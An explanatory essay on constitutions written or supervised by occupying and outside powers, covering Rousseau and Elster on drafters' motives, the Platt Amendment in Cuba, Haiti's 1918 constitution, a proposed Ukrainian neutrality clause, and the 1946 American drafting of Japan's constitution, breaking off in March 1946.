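# Constitutions Drafted or Supervised by Occupying and Outside Powers

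## What an outside drafter is, and why one might write fairer rules

A constitution creates the offices of a state, sets out how people come to hold them, and limits what officeholders may do. Local politicians write most constitutions, but foreign powers have sometimes written them or told local drafters what they must include. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in little more than a week in 1946. American, British and French commanders set terms for West Germany's 1949 Basic Law, which needed their approval. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is an annex to the 1995 peace agreement. The United States also shaped the constitutions of Cuba (1901), Haiti (1918) and Iraq (2005), in very different ways. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (2008), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 42 constitutions adopted since 1816 under foreign occupation or within three years of its end.

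An outside drafter is a foreign government, its officials or an international body that writes a country's constitution or sets binding limits on its contents. A foreign professor who advises the local drafters does not count if they can ignore the advice. People have long asked whether an outside drafter can be fairer than local ones, and the answer depends partly on the local drafters' failings.

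### Drafters who expect to hold office

People who write a constitution often go on to compete for office under it. That gives them a reason to write rules that keep them in power or protect their privileges, a motive referred to here as local self-interest. The Czech deputies who wrote their country's constitution in 1992 required parliament's consent before anyone could prosecute a deputy for any offense. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) observes that this in effect exempted them even from traffic fines.

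In Elster's account, private perks of that sort are fairly rare, and party interests do more harm. Large parties tend to want single-member districts, which favor the biggest party, while small parties want proportional representation. A party with a popular candidate for president wants a strong presidency. Institutions have interests too. The parliaments that wrote the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French one of 1946 tried to weaken the executive and strengthen parliament.

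An ordinary law that favours one party lasts until the other side wins an election and repeals it. A constitution is entrenched, which means that all or part of it is harder to change than ordinary law. In a later essay, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster notes that assemblies generally adopt a constitution by simple majority, but amending it usually takes a larger one. A narrow majority can therefore bind a later generation in which its supporters have become the minority.

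Some drafters have tried to avoid benefiting from the rules they wrote. At the American convention of 1787, Benjamin Franklin moved that senators should receive no salary, since several young men in the room would probably become senators and the public might think they had created jobs for themselves. The motion lost by five votes to six. In 1791 Robespierre proposed barring members of the French constituent assembly from the first ordinary legislature. The assembly agreed unanimously, though Elster suspects that many members were mainly afraid of looking selfish.

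It is hard to tell how common self-dealing is. Researchers at the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions, collected information on how 460 constitutions were made and reported a first test in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* They scored each text on 21 powers that a legislature might have. If drafters favor themselves, sitting legislatures should write constitutions that give the legislature more power than special assemblies do, and rulers should write ones that give it less. Constitutions did give the legislature significantly less power when a president or other executive dominated the process, but those written by sitting legislatures gave it no more than those written by special assemblies. However, members of special assemblies may have expected to enter parliament themselves, and the scores don't cover the choice of electoral system,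 where Elster thinks party interest has its strongest effect. So there is decent evidence that rulers write constitutions in their own favor, while the evidence that legislators do so rests more on particular cases.

### Rousseau's legislator

The classic argument for bringing in an outsider comes from the *Social Contract* (1762) by the Geneva-born philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Book II, chapter 7 describes "the legislator", the person who drafts a people's founding laws. Rousseau's ideal legislator would see all human passions without feeling any of them, and would be willing to work for our happiness even though its own did not depend on ours. Rousseau concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws."

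Rousseau thinks the ideal lawgiver would be a god, so he looks for human arrangements that come close. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up the throne before he gave the city its laws. Rousseau says that most Greek towns had foreigners write their laws, and that many republics of modern Italy copied the custom, as did Geneva, which benefited from it. Geneva's foreigner was the French theologian Calvin, who had a large part in codifying its edicts. Rousseau argues that the same person should not both govern and write the laws, because the drafter's private aims would then shape the laws, and the laws would prolong the drafter's own injustices.

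Rousseau adds a second safeguard, which people who cite the Greek custom can easily leave out. The drafter has no right to legislate. Only the people can turn a draft into law, by a free vote, and they cannot give that right away even if they want to. The drafter therefore has what Rousseau calls "an authority that is no authority". He cannot use force, and he cannot use argument because ordinary people will not follow the reasoning. Rousseau says this is why ancient founders often credited their laws to the gods.

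An occupying general fits this picture of the legislator poorly. The Greek towns chose the foreigners who wrote their laws, whereas an occupier arrives uninvited. He also commands both men and laws, the combination Rousseau blames for bringing Rome to the edge of ruin under the decemvirs, a board of ten who held both powers. As a foreigner, the general can easily supply the distance that Rousseau wants, but he may lack the knowledge. Rousseau's ideal drafter stands wholly apart from the people yet knows them through and through, and his next chapter compares the wise legislator to an architect who tests the ground before putting up a large building.

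### Interest, passion and reason

Elster gives the modern version of the problem, sorting the motives of constitution-makers into interest, passion and reason. Interest can be that of a person, a group such as a party or region, or an institution such as parliament. Passion covers both sudden impulses and lasting emotions, such as hatred between ethnic groups. Reason, as he uses the term, means an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights.

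Elster objects to the idea, often repeated, that a constitution is chains that Peter puts on when sober to restrain Peter when drunk. He argues that countries mostly write constitutions in a crisis, when Peter is not especially sober, and that the drafters usually share the prejudices they are supposed to restrain. In Bulgaria in 1990 and 1991, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting and adopted some of the most illiberal clauses in the new constitutions of Eastern Europe, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority.

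Elster writes in a footnote that standing passions can be overcome if the drafters work under foreign supervision, or if a small and enlightened local minority does the writing. His example is Romania, where strong pressure from the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, got illiberal clauses removed from the first draft. This is only one example, and the Council was not an occupying power. But the mechanism is plausible, because a foreigner who has no part in a local hatred has no wish to write it into law. The footnote discusses only passion, not whether a foreigner is equally free of self-interest.

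Not everyone accepts the threefold scheme. Seidman (2009), in *Comments on Elster*, asks whether anyone can keep interest, passion and reason apart. Brown (2008), in *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting*, notes that most liberal constitutional thinkers have come to accept that passion and bargaining will inevitably play some part. Elster too now accepts that when the interests of Catholics and Protestants diverge, or those of French and English speakers, no well-defined public interest exists that could override bargaining between them. Even an impartial foreigner may therefore find that no neutral constitution is possible in a divided country, only different ways of sharing power, each of which some group will see as a defeat.

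Elster also distinguishes between upstream and downstream constraints on drafters. Upstream constraints are set before the work starts, when whoever convenes the assembly tells it what to do or what to leave alone. Downstream constraints come from the need for approval afterwards, which leads drafters to consider what the approving body will accept. One authority often imposes both, as the Western Allies did in Germany. Neither kind has much effect if drafters can ignore it without consequence. The American convention of 1787, for example, was instructed to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation but wrote a new constitution instead.

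### What the outsider may want

Outside drafters will not live under the rules they write. This means they have no stake in the local contest, which is the case for using them, but also that they do not suffer when the rules fail, which is the case against. At the 1787 convention, George Mason of Virginia argued that even selfish delegates should want rules that protected everyone, including the poor, because however rich they were, their descendants would soon be scattered through the lowest classes of society. No one on the American staff in Tokyo in 1946 could have reasoned that way about Japan. A foreign official goes home after helping to write a disastrous constitution, while a local politician may lose office, property or worse.

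The foreign power may also want something from the country. An outside interest is whatever that power gains from a clause, and four kinds are common.

An outside power's most obvious interest is security. According to Elster, the occupying powers in Germany pressed for strong states because they feared that a strong central government might lead to another authoritarian regime. An outside power may also have a financial interest, such as debts owed to its banks, or land and contracts its citizens want. It may want to spread its ideas. Elkins and colleagues think the American and Soviet wish to advance rival ideologies helps explain why so many occupation constitutions date from the Cold War. Finally, it may want to leave quickly and with its reputation intact. Occupations are expensive, and the British in Germany wanted to be rid of the cost. A finished constitution lets a departing government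 show that it achieved something.

None of these has to hurt the people who live under the clause. Many Germans had their own reasons to fear a new dictatorship. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* allows that outsiders may supply better institutions than local drafters had the knowledge or resources to design, but considers it just as possible that they will bring in provisions made for somebody else's needs. The outsider's interest overlaps with the country's only by luck, and the outsider's own explanations will not show where the overlap ends. Elster notes that groups pursuing their own interests nearly always argue in public for the common good, and there is no reason to expect foreign ministries to be different.

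### Three degrees of control

Outside drafters have worked in three main ways. Some wrote the text, as the Americans did in Japan. Others left the writing to local people but set limits beforehand and kept the right to approve the result, as the Allies did in West Germany. In Bosnia, foreign mediators brokered a deal between warring leaders and made the constitution part of the peace treaty.

Dann and Al-Ali's *The Internationalized Pouvoir Constituant* (2006) ranks cases by whether outside influence was total, partial or marginal. The *pouvoir constituant* is the power to make a constitution, which the tradition of the French Revolution assigns to the nation alone. South Africa is the paper's example of marginal influence, because local drafters asked for foreign advice and kept control. Iraq falls in the broad middle category, partial influence. Bosnia is the example of total influence,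 because the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia negotiated outside the country, and their signatures brought the constitution into force without a popular vote.

These methods differ in how much influence they give the outsider, and also in how local politicians can shape the text. When a foreigner hands over a finished draft, local politicians have to fight for every change. When the foreigner holds a veto, they write the text themselves and can serve their own interests wherever the foreigner does not much care. A foreign broker needs signatures from the leaders in the negotiations, so those leaders can demand concessions that people outside the talks cannot.

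### Occupation, approval and what makes a constitution last

The Hague Convention of 1907 treats land as occupied once an enemy army is in actual control of it. Elkins and colleagues distinguish occupation from colonisation by whether the country was previously an independent state. An occupation constitution is one written while the foreign army is in control, although their dataset also includes constitutions written in the three years after it leaves. Modern law requires an occupier to leave a country's basic institutions alone, a rule that caused much argument over Iraq.

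Ratification is the formal approval that turns a draft into law, by a vote of a legislature, a special assembly or the whole electorate. It is the closest thing in practice to Rousseau's free vote, but voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the whole package. If a foreign army is waiting for the result, people may vote yes only because they want it to leave, so a yes is little evidence that they support any one clause.

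Whether a constitution lasts after the army leaves depends on whether it is self-enforcing. If one company breaks a contract, the other can go to court, but the parties to a constitution normally have no higher authority to enforce it. Elkins and colleagues adopt an account from game theory in which a constitution lasts when every group able to overturn it expects to do worse by trying. Each group compares what it gets under the present rules with what it would probably get from a fight, allowing for the chance of losing and the damage from the fight itself. Groups that lose elections must also expect to do better under the rules, or they will try to overturn them.

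Ordinary citizens can tip that calculation by resisting a government that breaks the rules, but few will take the risk alone. A written text helps by defining what counts as a violation, so that each person can expect others to object at the same time. This works only if people know the text and respect it. Elkins and colleagues think occupation constitutions start at a disadvantage in both respects, because a small circle writes them and they look foreign. A foreign guarantor may make things worse. If citizens expect the occupier to punish violations, they have little reason to organise and never get used to doing so. Local leaders may also sign terms they don't intend to keep, simply to get the foreigners out. The political scientist Peter Burnell, whose argument appears in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, sees this in the Lancaster House Agreement of 1979, which preceded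 Zimbabwe's independence. Once the guarantor leaves, everyone reconsiders whether to uphold the constitution. On a simple average, occupation constitutions don't last as long as others, though Japan's has outlived nearly all of them.

Motives are hard to observe, and clauses are easier. So the same four questions apply to each case:

1. Who held the pen? The official author is sometimes a cover story, and the power to reject a draft can matter as much as the power to write one.
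2. Which clauses did the outsider insist on, and who gained from them? A demand that the foreign power would not drop is better evidence of what it wanted than its speeches are.
3. Which local interests did the outsider block, and which did it let through? An outsider can stop one faction from rigging the rules and hand the advantage to another, sometimes without noticing.
4. What became of those clauses once outside power ended? Local politicians who were then free to repeal a clause, and kept it, had presumably found some use for it.

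## Cuba in 1901 and Haiti in 1918: clauses written for the occupier

The clearest cases of an occupier writing its own interests into another country's constitution are Cuba in 1901 and Haiti in 1918, both occupied by American troops at the time. In Cuba, the United States let a local convention write the constitution and then demanded an appendix. In Haiti, it supplied the whole text, and when the legislature refused to pass it, US marines closed the legislature.

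### The price of withdrawal

When the United States went to war with Spain in April 1898, the Senate adopted a pledge by Senator Henry Teller of Colorado that the country would not annex Cuba. The pledge disclaimed any intention to rule the island "except for pacification thereof" and promised to leave the government to the Cubans afterwards. Spain lost, and an American military government under General Leonard Wood took over. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* credits the military government with organizing a school system, putting the finances in order and making real progress against yellow fever.

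Wood called a constitutional convention, which sat in Havana from November 1900 to February 1901. The delegates finished a constitution but did not carry out Wood's instruction to provide for relations with the United States, according to American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution*. So Elihu Root, the secretary of war, drafted the terms himself. Senator Orville Platt of Connecticut presented them, and Congress passed them on March 2, 1901, as a rider to the bill that funded the army. (A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, so that anyone who wants the bill has to take the rider too.)

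The Platt Amendment begins by citing Teller's pledge of 1898 and then attaches a condition to it. The president could leave Cuba "to its people" as soon as it had a government under a constitution that defined its relations with the United States "substantially as follows", and eight clauses came next. This was a downstream constraint in Elster's sense, because the delegates could write what they liked but the army would stay until Washington approved. The pledge had set no date for leaving and had let the Americans judge when Cuba was pacified.

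### The eight clauses

Clause I barred Cuba from signing any treaty that would impair its independence and from giving a foreign power a foothold on the island for military or other purposes. Clause VII required Cuba to sell or lease land to the United States for naval stations and coaling stations, where steamships refueled. Together, the two clauses made the United States the only foreign power that could have naval bases in Cuba.

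Clause II barred Cuba from taking on more debt than its ordinary revenues could service after the government had paid its running costs. A prudent Cuban finance minister might have wanted that rule anyway. It also suited Washington, because unpaid European creditors could give their governments a reason to send warships.

In clause III, Cuba consented to American intervention to preserve its independence and to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a government is adequate, and in practice the United States decided because it had the troops.

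Clause V, on sanitation, is the best example of overlapping interests. It required Cuba to carry out plans to clean up its cities. Its stated purpose was to protect the people and commerce of Cuba and "the commerce of the southern ports of the United States". Epidemics travelled by ship, so Havana and New Orleans both stood to benefit.

Other clauses offered Cubans much less. Clause IV validated everything the military government had done and protected rights lawfully acquired under it, which limited any Cuban government's ability to reopen deals made during the occupation. Clause VI left the Isle of Pines, a large island off the southwest coast, outside Cuba's boundaries until a later treaty settled who owned it.

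Clause VIII required Cuba to repeat all of these terms in a permanent treaty. Root probably wanted a treaty because changing it would require American consent, while Cubans could later amend their constitution alone. The treaty followed in 1903, so deleting the appendix would no longer have freed Cuba from its terms.

### Sixteen votes to eleven

The convention at first refused. *Origin and purpose of the Platt Amendment* records that Root sent an official reading of the amendment in a dispatch of April 3, which Wood passed to a committee of delegates. The convention then accepted the terms with its own modifications and interpretations. *Cubans Get a Tip from Uncle Sam*, a newspaper report of the time, states that after a cabinet meeting of more than an hour and a half, the administration decided that this was not "substantial" compliance. The Cubans could not write their own understanding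 of the clauses into the constitution, even though Root had explained the clauses in his dispatch.

The American government used an inducement as well as a threat. *Milestones*, the State Department's history, says that it promised a trade treaty guaranteeing Cuban sugar access to the US market. On June 12, 1901, the convention adopted the amendment by 16 votes to 11, a margin that three delegates could have reversed by changing sides. The vote is weak evidence of what Cubans thought of the clauses, since the alternative was more military government, and delegates who grew sugar or depended on those who did had a further reason to vote yes.

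### Why a right to intervene can cause disorder

The United States used the amendment to intervene in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. Elkins and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Paul Carrington, think that American supervision contributed to Cuba's disorder. Carrington writes that the policy "begot precisely the sorts of disorder it had been intended to prevent", because each faction refused to compromise and tried to bring the Americans in on its side.

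Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding office is worth 100 to a party and being in opposition is worth 30. Rebels lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome, and gain nothing if the revolt fails. A party that has just lost an election and has a one in four chance of winning a fight can expect to gain 25 from it and lose 20, which leaves 5. This is less than the 30 it gets in opposition, so it stays there and the constitution holds without anyone's help.

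If a foreign army has the right to intervene whenever the government fails to protect life and property, the rebels no longer need to beat the government. They only need to burn enough sugar cane to show that it can't keep order, and hope that the Americans will replace it or hold a new election. If this raises their chance of office to 60 percent, the revolt is worth 60 less 20, or 40, which is better than waiting.

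The government could still prevent the revolt by offering its opponents something worth more than 40, such as a share of the posts or an honest recount. But the government has also read clause III, and if it expects American troops to rescue it, it has little reason to make such an offer. A revolt can therefore break out when both sides hope for American help, even though they can't both be right about whom the Americans will support.

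The intervention of 1906 is a good example. Liberals took up arms after an election they said the government had rigged. President Tomás Estrada Palma asked the United States for troops, then resigned rather than accept the compromise American envoys proposed. An American provisional government ran Cuba until 1909.

It is harder to say how much of Cuba's instability the clause caused, because the island had just been through a long war and nobody can observe the same Cuba without the Platt Amendment. But the mechanism doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Cuba, and a guarantor who sincerely wants order creates the same temptation as one acting in bad faith. The same worry arose in the 1990s over the Bonn powers, which let a foreign official in Bosnia impose laws and dismiss politicians.

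### What outlived the repeal

By 1934 Cuban nationalism and wide criticism of the amendment had made it politically damaging to keep. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had promised Latin America less interference under his Good Neighbor policy, agreed with Cuba to cancel it. The United States kept its lease on Guantánamo Bay, where it had built its main Cuban naval base under clause VII, and the base is still in operation.

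The United States gave up the right that had repeatedly drawn its troops into Cuban quarrels but kept the harbor, which suggests that it valued the harbor more. The lease has lasted because ending it requires the consent of both governments, so its survival doesn't show that Cubans found it useful.

### Haiti: a legislature that said no

American marines landed in Haiti in 1915. The stated purpose, according to History News Network's *FDR Did Not Write the Constitution for Haiti* (2004), was to stop European powers from invading to collect millions of dollars in debts. That August, according to an account reposted by Brewminate, the Americans forced the legislature to elect a friendly president, Philippe Sudré Dartiguenave. An agreement between the two countries then gave the United States control of Haitian finances and the right to intervene whenever it thought necessary. It also created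 the Gendarmerie, a new armed police force under marine control. *Introduction to the U.S. Occupation of Haiti* notes that Haiti could not cede land to any nation other than the United States.

*A New Treaty and a New Constitution* says the constitution that came next was meant to let foreigners own land and to settle the legal doubts about the intervention. Haiti had won independence from France in 1804 through a revolt of enslaved people, and its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, forbade foreigners to own land so that they could never use it to regain control. All 16 constitutions since then had kept the ban.

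The National City Bank of New York, now Citigroup, had lobbied for easier foreign investment and ownership, according to Bucknell University's *The dissolution of the Haitian legislature* (2017), which relies on the historian Hans Schmidt. In 1917 the National Assembly refused the American text and drafted an anti-American constitution of its own. On June 19 the marine officer Smedley Butler led a group of marines into the chamber and dissolved the assembly. Country Studies' *The United States Occupation, 1915-34* attributes the dissolution to President Dartiguenave, but the difference is less important because he owed his office to the Americans. He gained from the dissolution, since he kept his post and no longer had a legislature to answer to. Haiti did not have another elected legislature for more than a decade.

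With the assembly gone, the occupiers put the text to a popular vote in 1918. The official count was 98,225 in favor (99.2 percent) and 768 against. A clause that overturned a rule most Haitians had supported for over a century would not have won by that margin in a free vote, and gendarmerie officers had orders to arrest anyone who spoke against the constitution in public. Less than five percent of the population took part. The population figure includes children, so turnout among eligible voters was somewhat higher, but most Haitians still stayed away.

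Haiti's 1918 plebiscite kept Rousseau's second safeguard, the free vote of the people, only as a formality. It also let the occupiers avoid a rival draft like the one the assembly had written.

### Who wrote it, and who hoped to gain

While running for vice president in 1920, Franklin Roosevelt told reporters, "The facts are that I wrote Haiti's constitution, myself." He had been assistant secretary of the navy when the marines ran Haiti. Talking Points Memo's *Franklin Roosevelt* recounts that the boast caused him trouble when he sought Black Americans' votes in his 1932 presidential campaign.

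The claim was probably untrue. The History News Network piece calls it a lie, and Country Studies says only that Roosevelt "purportedly" wrote the text, although some histories still repeat the claim as fact. Schmidt judges that Roosevelt did little on his visit to Haiti beyond endorsing the marines, attending ceremonies and looking into investments for himself. Bucknell University's *Franklin D Roosevelt in Haiti* (2017) reports that he wanted to set up a plantation with two partners, a cousin in the marines and John McIlhenny, the highest-ranking American civilian in the country. He spent the visit scouting for sites, expecting the new constitution to make the purchase legal. McIlhenny later became financial adviser to Haiti, with practical control over its finances, and the conflict of interest kept him out of the deal.

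The plantation is better evidence of outside interest than Roosevelt's boast, whether or not he drafted any of the constitution. Officials running the occupation hoped to buy land under the clause, so they stood to gain from it personally, rather than through some general advantage to the United States.

### The occupiers' defense

American officials had some serious arguments for these clauses. Both countries were weak states close to American shores, and debt or disorder could bring European gunboats. If the United States left without safeguards, it might have to come back.

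The defense of the Cuban clauses accounts for about half of them. The limits on treaties and debt fit the fear of European intervention, clause III fits the concern for order, and the sanitation clause achieved its stated purpose. But fear of Europe does not explain why Cuba had to leave the Isle of Pines out of its constitutional boundaries. Clause VII justifies a naval base as protection for Cuba, and a base would have helped against a European fleet. But the clause also cites the United States' own defense, and the base remained long after Spain, Germany or any other power threatened Havana.

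The timing of Haiti's 1918 constitution is a problem for its defenders. The 1915 agreement had already given the United States control of Haiti's finances and police and the right to intervene, so neither debts nor public order required a new constitution. The occupation may have required one for legal cover, but that would not explain the land clause. The State Department offered a different argument for the clause in 1927. In a text on ZNetwork, Noam Chomsky quotes the department as admitting to "rather highhanded methods" while insisting that Haiti could not progress without foreign capital.

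The argument for foreign land ownership deserves serious consideration. Haiti was poor, and investors like to own the land they build on. The assembly's refusal may not have been purely patriotic, since Haitian landowners gained from a rule that shut out richer buyers. An impartial drafter might have proposed some opening to foreign owners, but would not have closed the legislature that disagreed or arrested critics before the vote. Haitian drafters later found a middle course in the constitution of 1987, which lets foreigners who live in Haiti own property for the needs of their stay, with a limit of one home in any district.

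### A neutrality clause for Ukraine

A similar demand appeared in November 2025, when the Trump administration put forward a 28-point peace plan for Ukraine and Russia. In the draft that Axios obtained and published as *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025), point 7 begins: "Ukraine agrees to enshrine in its constitution that it will not join NATO". NATO, in turn, agrees to add a provision to its statutes that it will not admit Ukraine in the future. The version in The Star's *Draft of U.S.-backed peace proposal for Ukraine* (2025) has "bylaws" instead of "statutes" but contains the same demand on Ukraine.

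The clause resembles the first one in the Platt Amendment, which also restricted a smaller country's dealings with its neighbor's rivals. Telyashev (2026) notes in *Zelensky Refused to Enshrine Ukraine's Neutrality in the Constitution*, written for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, that Ukraine's constitution has named NATO membership as a strategic goal since 2019, so the clause would have reversed an existing provision. The plan also required more of Ukraine, which had to change its constitution, than of Russia, which under point 16 had only to "enshrine in law" a policy of non-aggression.

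Keeping Ukraine out of NATO is a long-standing Russian demand. Washington was more interested in getting a deal quickly and in commercial terms elsewhere in the plan, such as half the profits from investing $100 billion of frozen Russian assets in Ukraine. According to Axios, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff wrote the draft. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, contributed to it, and Witkoff also sought the views of the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev. CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* reports that observers thought some of the text came from Russian because it read like a translation.

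Events over the following year support that reading. In October 2026 the American outline still had Ukraine giving up its NATO bid, now in return for European Union membership and an investment program, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). A few weeks later, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the envoys had asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the eastern region of Donbas if it joined NATO, according to Lucas's *Ukraine War, Day 1,725* (2026). Negotiators who could offer membership a year after demanding a constitutional ban on it were probably never strongly committed to the ban.

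Zelensky refused to give up more territory. He also said that Ukraine was not in NATO at present but would not make neutrality a constitutional requirement, in remarks covered by Hindustan Times' *Zelensky says Ukraine's neutrality won't be enshrined in Constitution* (2026) on November 14. The delegates in Havana also knew that a later government can change a policy but not a clause backed by a treaty. Zelensky can refuse because, unlike them, he has an army in the field and other backers in Europe. *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that on December 2 American and European officials were still working on concepts to send to Moscow. Ukraine had not agreed to a neutrality clause by then.

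## Japan in 1946: how American officials wrote the draft and what Japanese officials changed

In Japan, as in Haiti, American officers wrote a whole constitution for a country they occupied. But Japan still had a working government, and its ministers and legal officials bargained over the American text from February 1946 until the legislature passed it in October. They won several important changes.

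### The cabinet's light revision

Japan surrendered in August 1945 on the terms of the Potsdam Declaration, in which the Allies promised to withdraw once the Japanese people had freely set up a peaceful and responsible government. Until then General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), ruled through the existing Japanese cabinet.

The Meiji Constitution of 1889, still in force, made the emperor sovereign. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), a policy paper from Washington, lists its faults. Advisers around the throne chose the prime minister. If the Diet, Japan's parliament, rejected a budget, the previous year's took effect. The army and navy ministers had to be serving officers, so either service could bring down a cabinet by making its minister resign. The House of Peers had nearly the same powers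 as the elected house, and about half its members were nobles. A serious reform would therefore have taken power from courtiers, generals and peers.

On October 4, 1945, MacArthur told Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, that the constitution must change. Konoe started work, but a new cabinet under Kijuro Shidehara argued that revision was the cabinet's job. MacArthur's headquarters disowned Konoe after an outcry in Japan and abroad. Shidehara gave the task to Joji Matsumoto, a minister without portfolio, whose committee of legal scholars first met on October 27.

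Matsumoto wanted ministers to answer to the Diet for all affairs of state and wanted stronger protection for people's rights. But his outline kept the emperor's overall authority and still called the Japanese "subjects". Officials also planned a special body to debate the revision, whose members the emperor would appoint, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, an archive of the drafting papers.

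Party cabinets had governed under the same constitution in the 1920s, so a moderate lawyer could have thought a light revision was enough. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the outline's limited changes to self-interest alone. In a letter to General Whitney dated 15 February 1946, Jiro Shirasu, an aide to the foreign minister, called Matsumoto a "whole hearted liberal". Still, the outline would have left much power with the kind of people who were writing it.

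### A private draft that the Americans read

Political parties, scholars and private citizens were writing constitutions too. The Americans paid most attention to one from the Constitution Investigation Association, a private group of scholars, who gave it to the cabinet on December 26. *The genesis of Articles 10 and 14* (Wetherall, 2007) reproduces several of its clauses. The association proposed to make the people sovereign and keep the emperor for ceremonies. It also proposed to abolish titles, ban racial discrimination and give men and women equal rights in public and private life.

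Lieutenant Colonel Milo Rowell, a lawyer at MacArthur's general headquarters (GHQ), reviewed a translation of a private group's proposed constitutional revision on January 11, 1946. In GHQ's *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group* (1946), he found it "democratic and acceptable" but wanted additions. Japanese police had held people for months or years without charge while trying to force confessions, so he asked for speedy public trials, a right to a lawyer and protection against self-incrimination. He also wanted courts to have the power to strike down laws, though the Diet could reverse those rulings by a two-thirds vote.

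Rowell also objected to a promise of compensation for anyone acquitted of a crime, because he thought the police would extort even more confessions to save the state from paying. Rousseau wanted legislators to have this kind of local knowledge, and Rowell had gained some of it by interviewing Japanese lawyers. The Diet later restored a right to compensation as Article 40.

Much of what Rowell and the association wanted appeared in the American draft a month later. Researchers found his memo in 1959, and the National Diet Library's page on Rowell's comments (2003) treats it as proof that the association's private draft greatly influenced the American one. The similarities support that, but Rowell also helped write the American draft, so some of them are to his own additions rather than to the association's draft.

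### The leak and the hurry

The United States lost the right to issue directives on constitutional reform in Japan when the Allies agreed to set up the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments in Washington with authority over the subject. So, as the National Diet Library explains, the United States sent MacArthur its policy paper on January 11 for his "information". The paper advised him to order reforms "only as a last resort", because the Japanese would be less likely to support changes they knew the Allies had imposed.

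On February 1, the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun printed a draft from Matsumoto's committee. The English version, *Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft* (1946), opens with "Japan is a monarchy" and leaves the emperor with the rights of sovereignty. Brigadier General Courtney Whitney headed the Government Section, which handled political reform at MacArthur's headquarters. According to the National Diet Library, he called the draft "extremely conservative" and suggested that the Americans write their own to "orient" the cabinet before it formally submitted a version he would have to reject.

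On the day of the leak, Whitney also sent MacArthur a legal opinion, GHQ's *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* (1946). He advised that MacArthur could take almost any action on the constitution, short of removing the emperor, until the Far Eastern Commission set its own policy. After that, any member of the Allied Council, a four-power advisory body in Tokyo, could stop him from issuing an order on the subject. But Whitney thought that approving a Japanese government proposal did not count as issuing an order, so a single council member could not delay it, though the commission could review it afterwards.

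The Far Eastern Commission was due to meet on February 26, so MacArthur had legal reasons both to hurry and to have the Japanese cabinet present the text as its own.

### The drafting week

On February 3 MacArthur gave Whitney about 150 words of instructions. They are now known as the MacArthur note and preserved as GHQ's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*. The emperor would remain at the head of the state, but would act under the constitution and in line with the people's will. Japan would give up war, "even for preserving its own security", and have no army, navy or air force. The "feudal system" would end, and noble titles outside the imperial family would lapse when their present holders died. MacArthur also asked, in the last line, for a budget process on the British model.

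The next morning Whitney told his staff that they were now a "constitutional convention", as Wilson Quarterly's *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* recounts. He ordered absolute secrecy. About twenty officers and civilians split into eight committees under a steering committee of three lawyers: Colonel Charles Kades, Commander Alfred Hussey and Rowell. All week, headquarters pressed the cabinet to submit its own proposal. Whitney knew by February 6 that the proposal would keep an army and navy, as he told MacArthur in *Check Sheet, Government Section to Commander-in-Chief*. Matsumoto delivered it on February 8, unaware that the Americans had nearly finished their own.

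MacArthur received the American draft on the evening of February 10 and approved almost all of it. His main change was to remove a clause that barred any future amendment from limiting or cancelling the rights in the constitution. The clause had already divided the staff, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003). Its removal suggests that MacArthur did not want to bind Japan permanently.

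### The meeting of February 13

Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, expected to discuss Matsumoto's outline when Whitney came to Yoshida's residence on February 13. GHQ's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946), written by three of Whitney's officers, describes the meeting, and the National Diet Library finds no major differences between it and Matsumoto's account. Whitney told the ministers that their outline was "wholly unacceptable". He handed over copies of the American text, in English, and went into the garden while they read. When Shirasu joined him there, six months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, Whitney remarked, "We are out here enjoying the warmth of atomic energy".

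Back inside, Whitney told the Japanese officials why they should accept the draft. MacArthur had protected the emperor from demands to investigate him as a war criminal, but he was "not omnipotent", and the new constitution would make the emperor "practically unassailable". Accepting it would also bring the end of the occupation closer. Whitney said it was the conservatives' last chance to stay in power, and that MacArthur would support them if they accepted but would put the draft's principles before the Japanese people himself if they refused.

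Whitney appealed directly to the Japanese politicians' self-interest, telling them that the way to keep their positions was to sponsor a constitution they disliked. He also told them that MacArthur "does not require this of you", which sounds odd next to a threat. The statement makes more sense in light of Whitney's legal opinion of February 1, since an offer that the cabinet accepted would not be an order.

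Yoshida asked Whitney to keep the matter secret. Whitney replied that the secrecy was for the ministers' "convenience and protection", not MacArthur's. The ministers did not want to look like messengers for a foreign general, but Whitney's reply was half true at best, because MacArthur also needed the text to pass as Japanese to keep the Far Eastern Commission out and to win public support.

### From an English draft to a Japanese law

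The cabinet asked Whitney to reconsider, and he refused. Shidehara saw MacArthur on February 21, and the ministers accepted the draft in principle the next day. Matsumoto then wrote a Japanese version with two officials of the cabinet's legislation bureau, Toshio Irie and Tatsuo Sato. The Americans kept hurrying them, so they submitted their version on March 4 without an English translation, according to the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)*.

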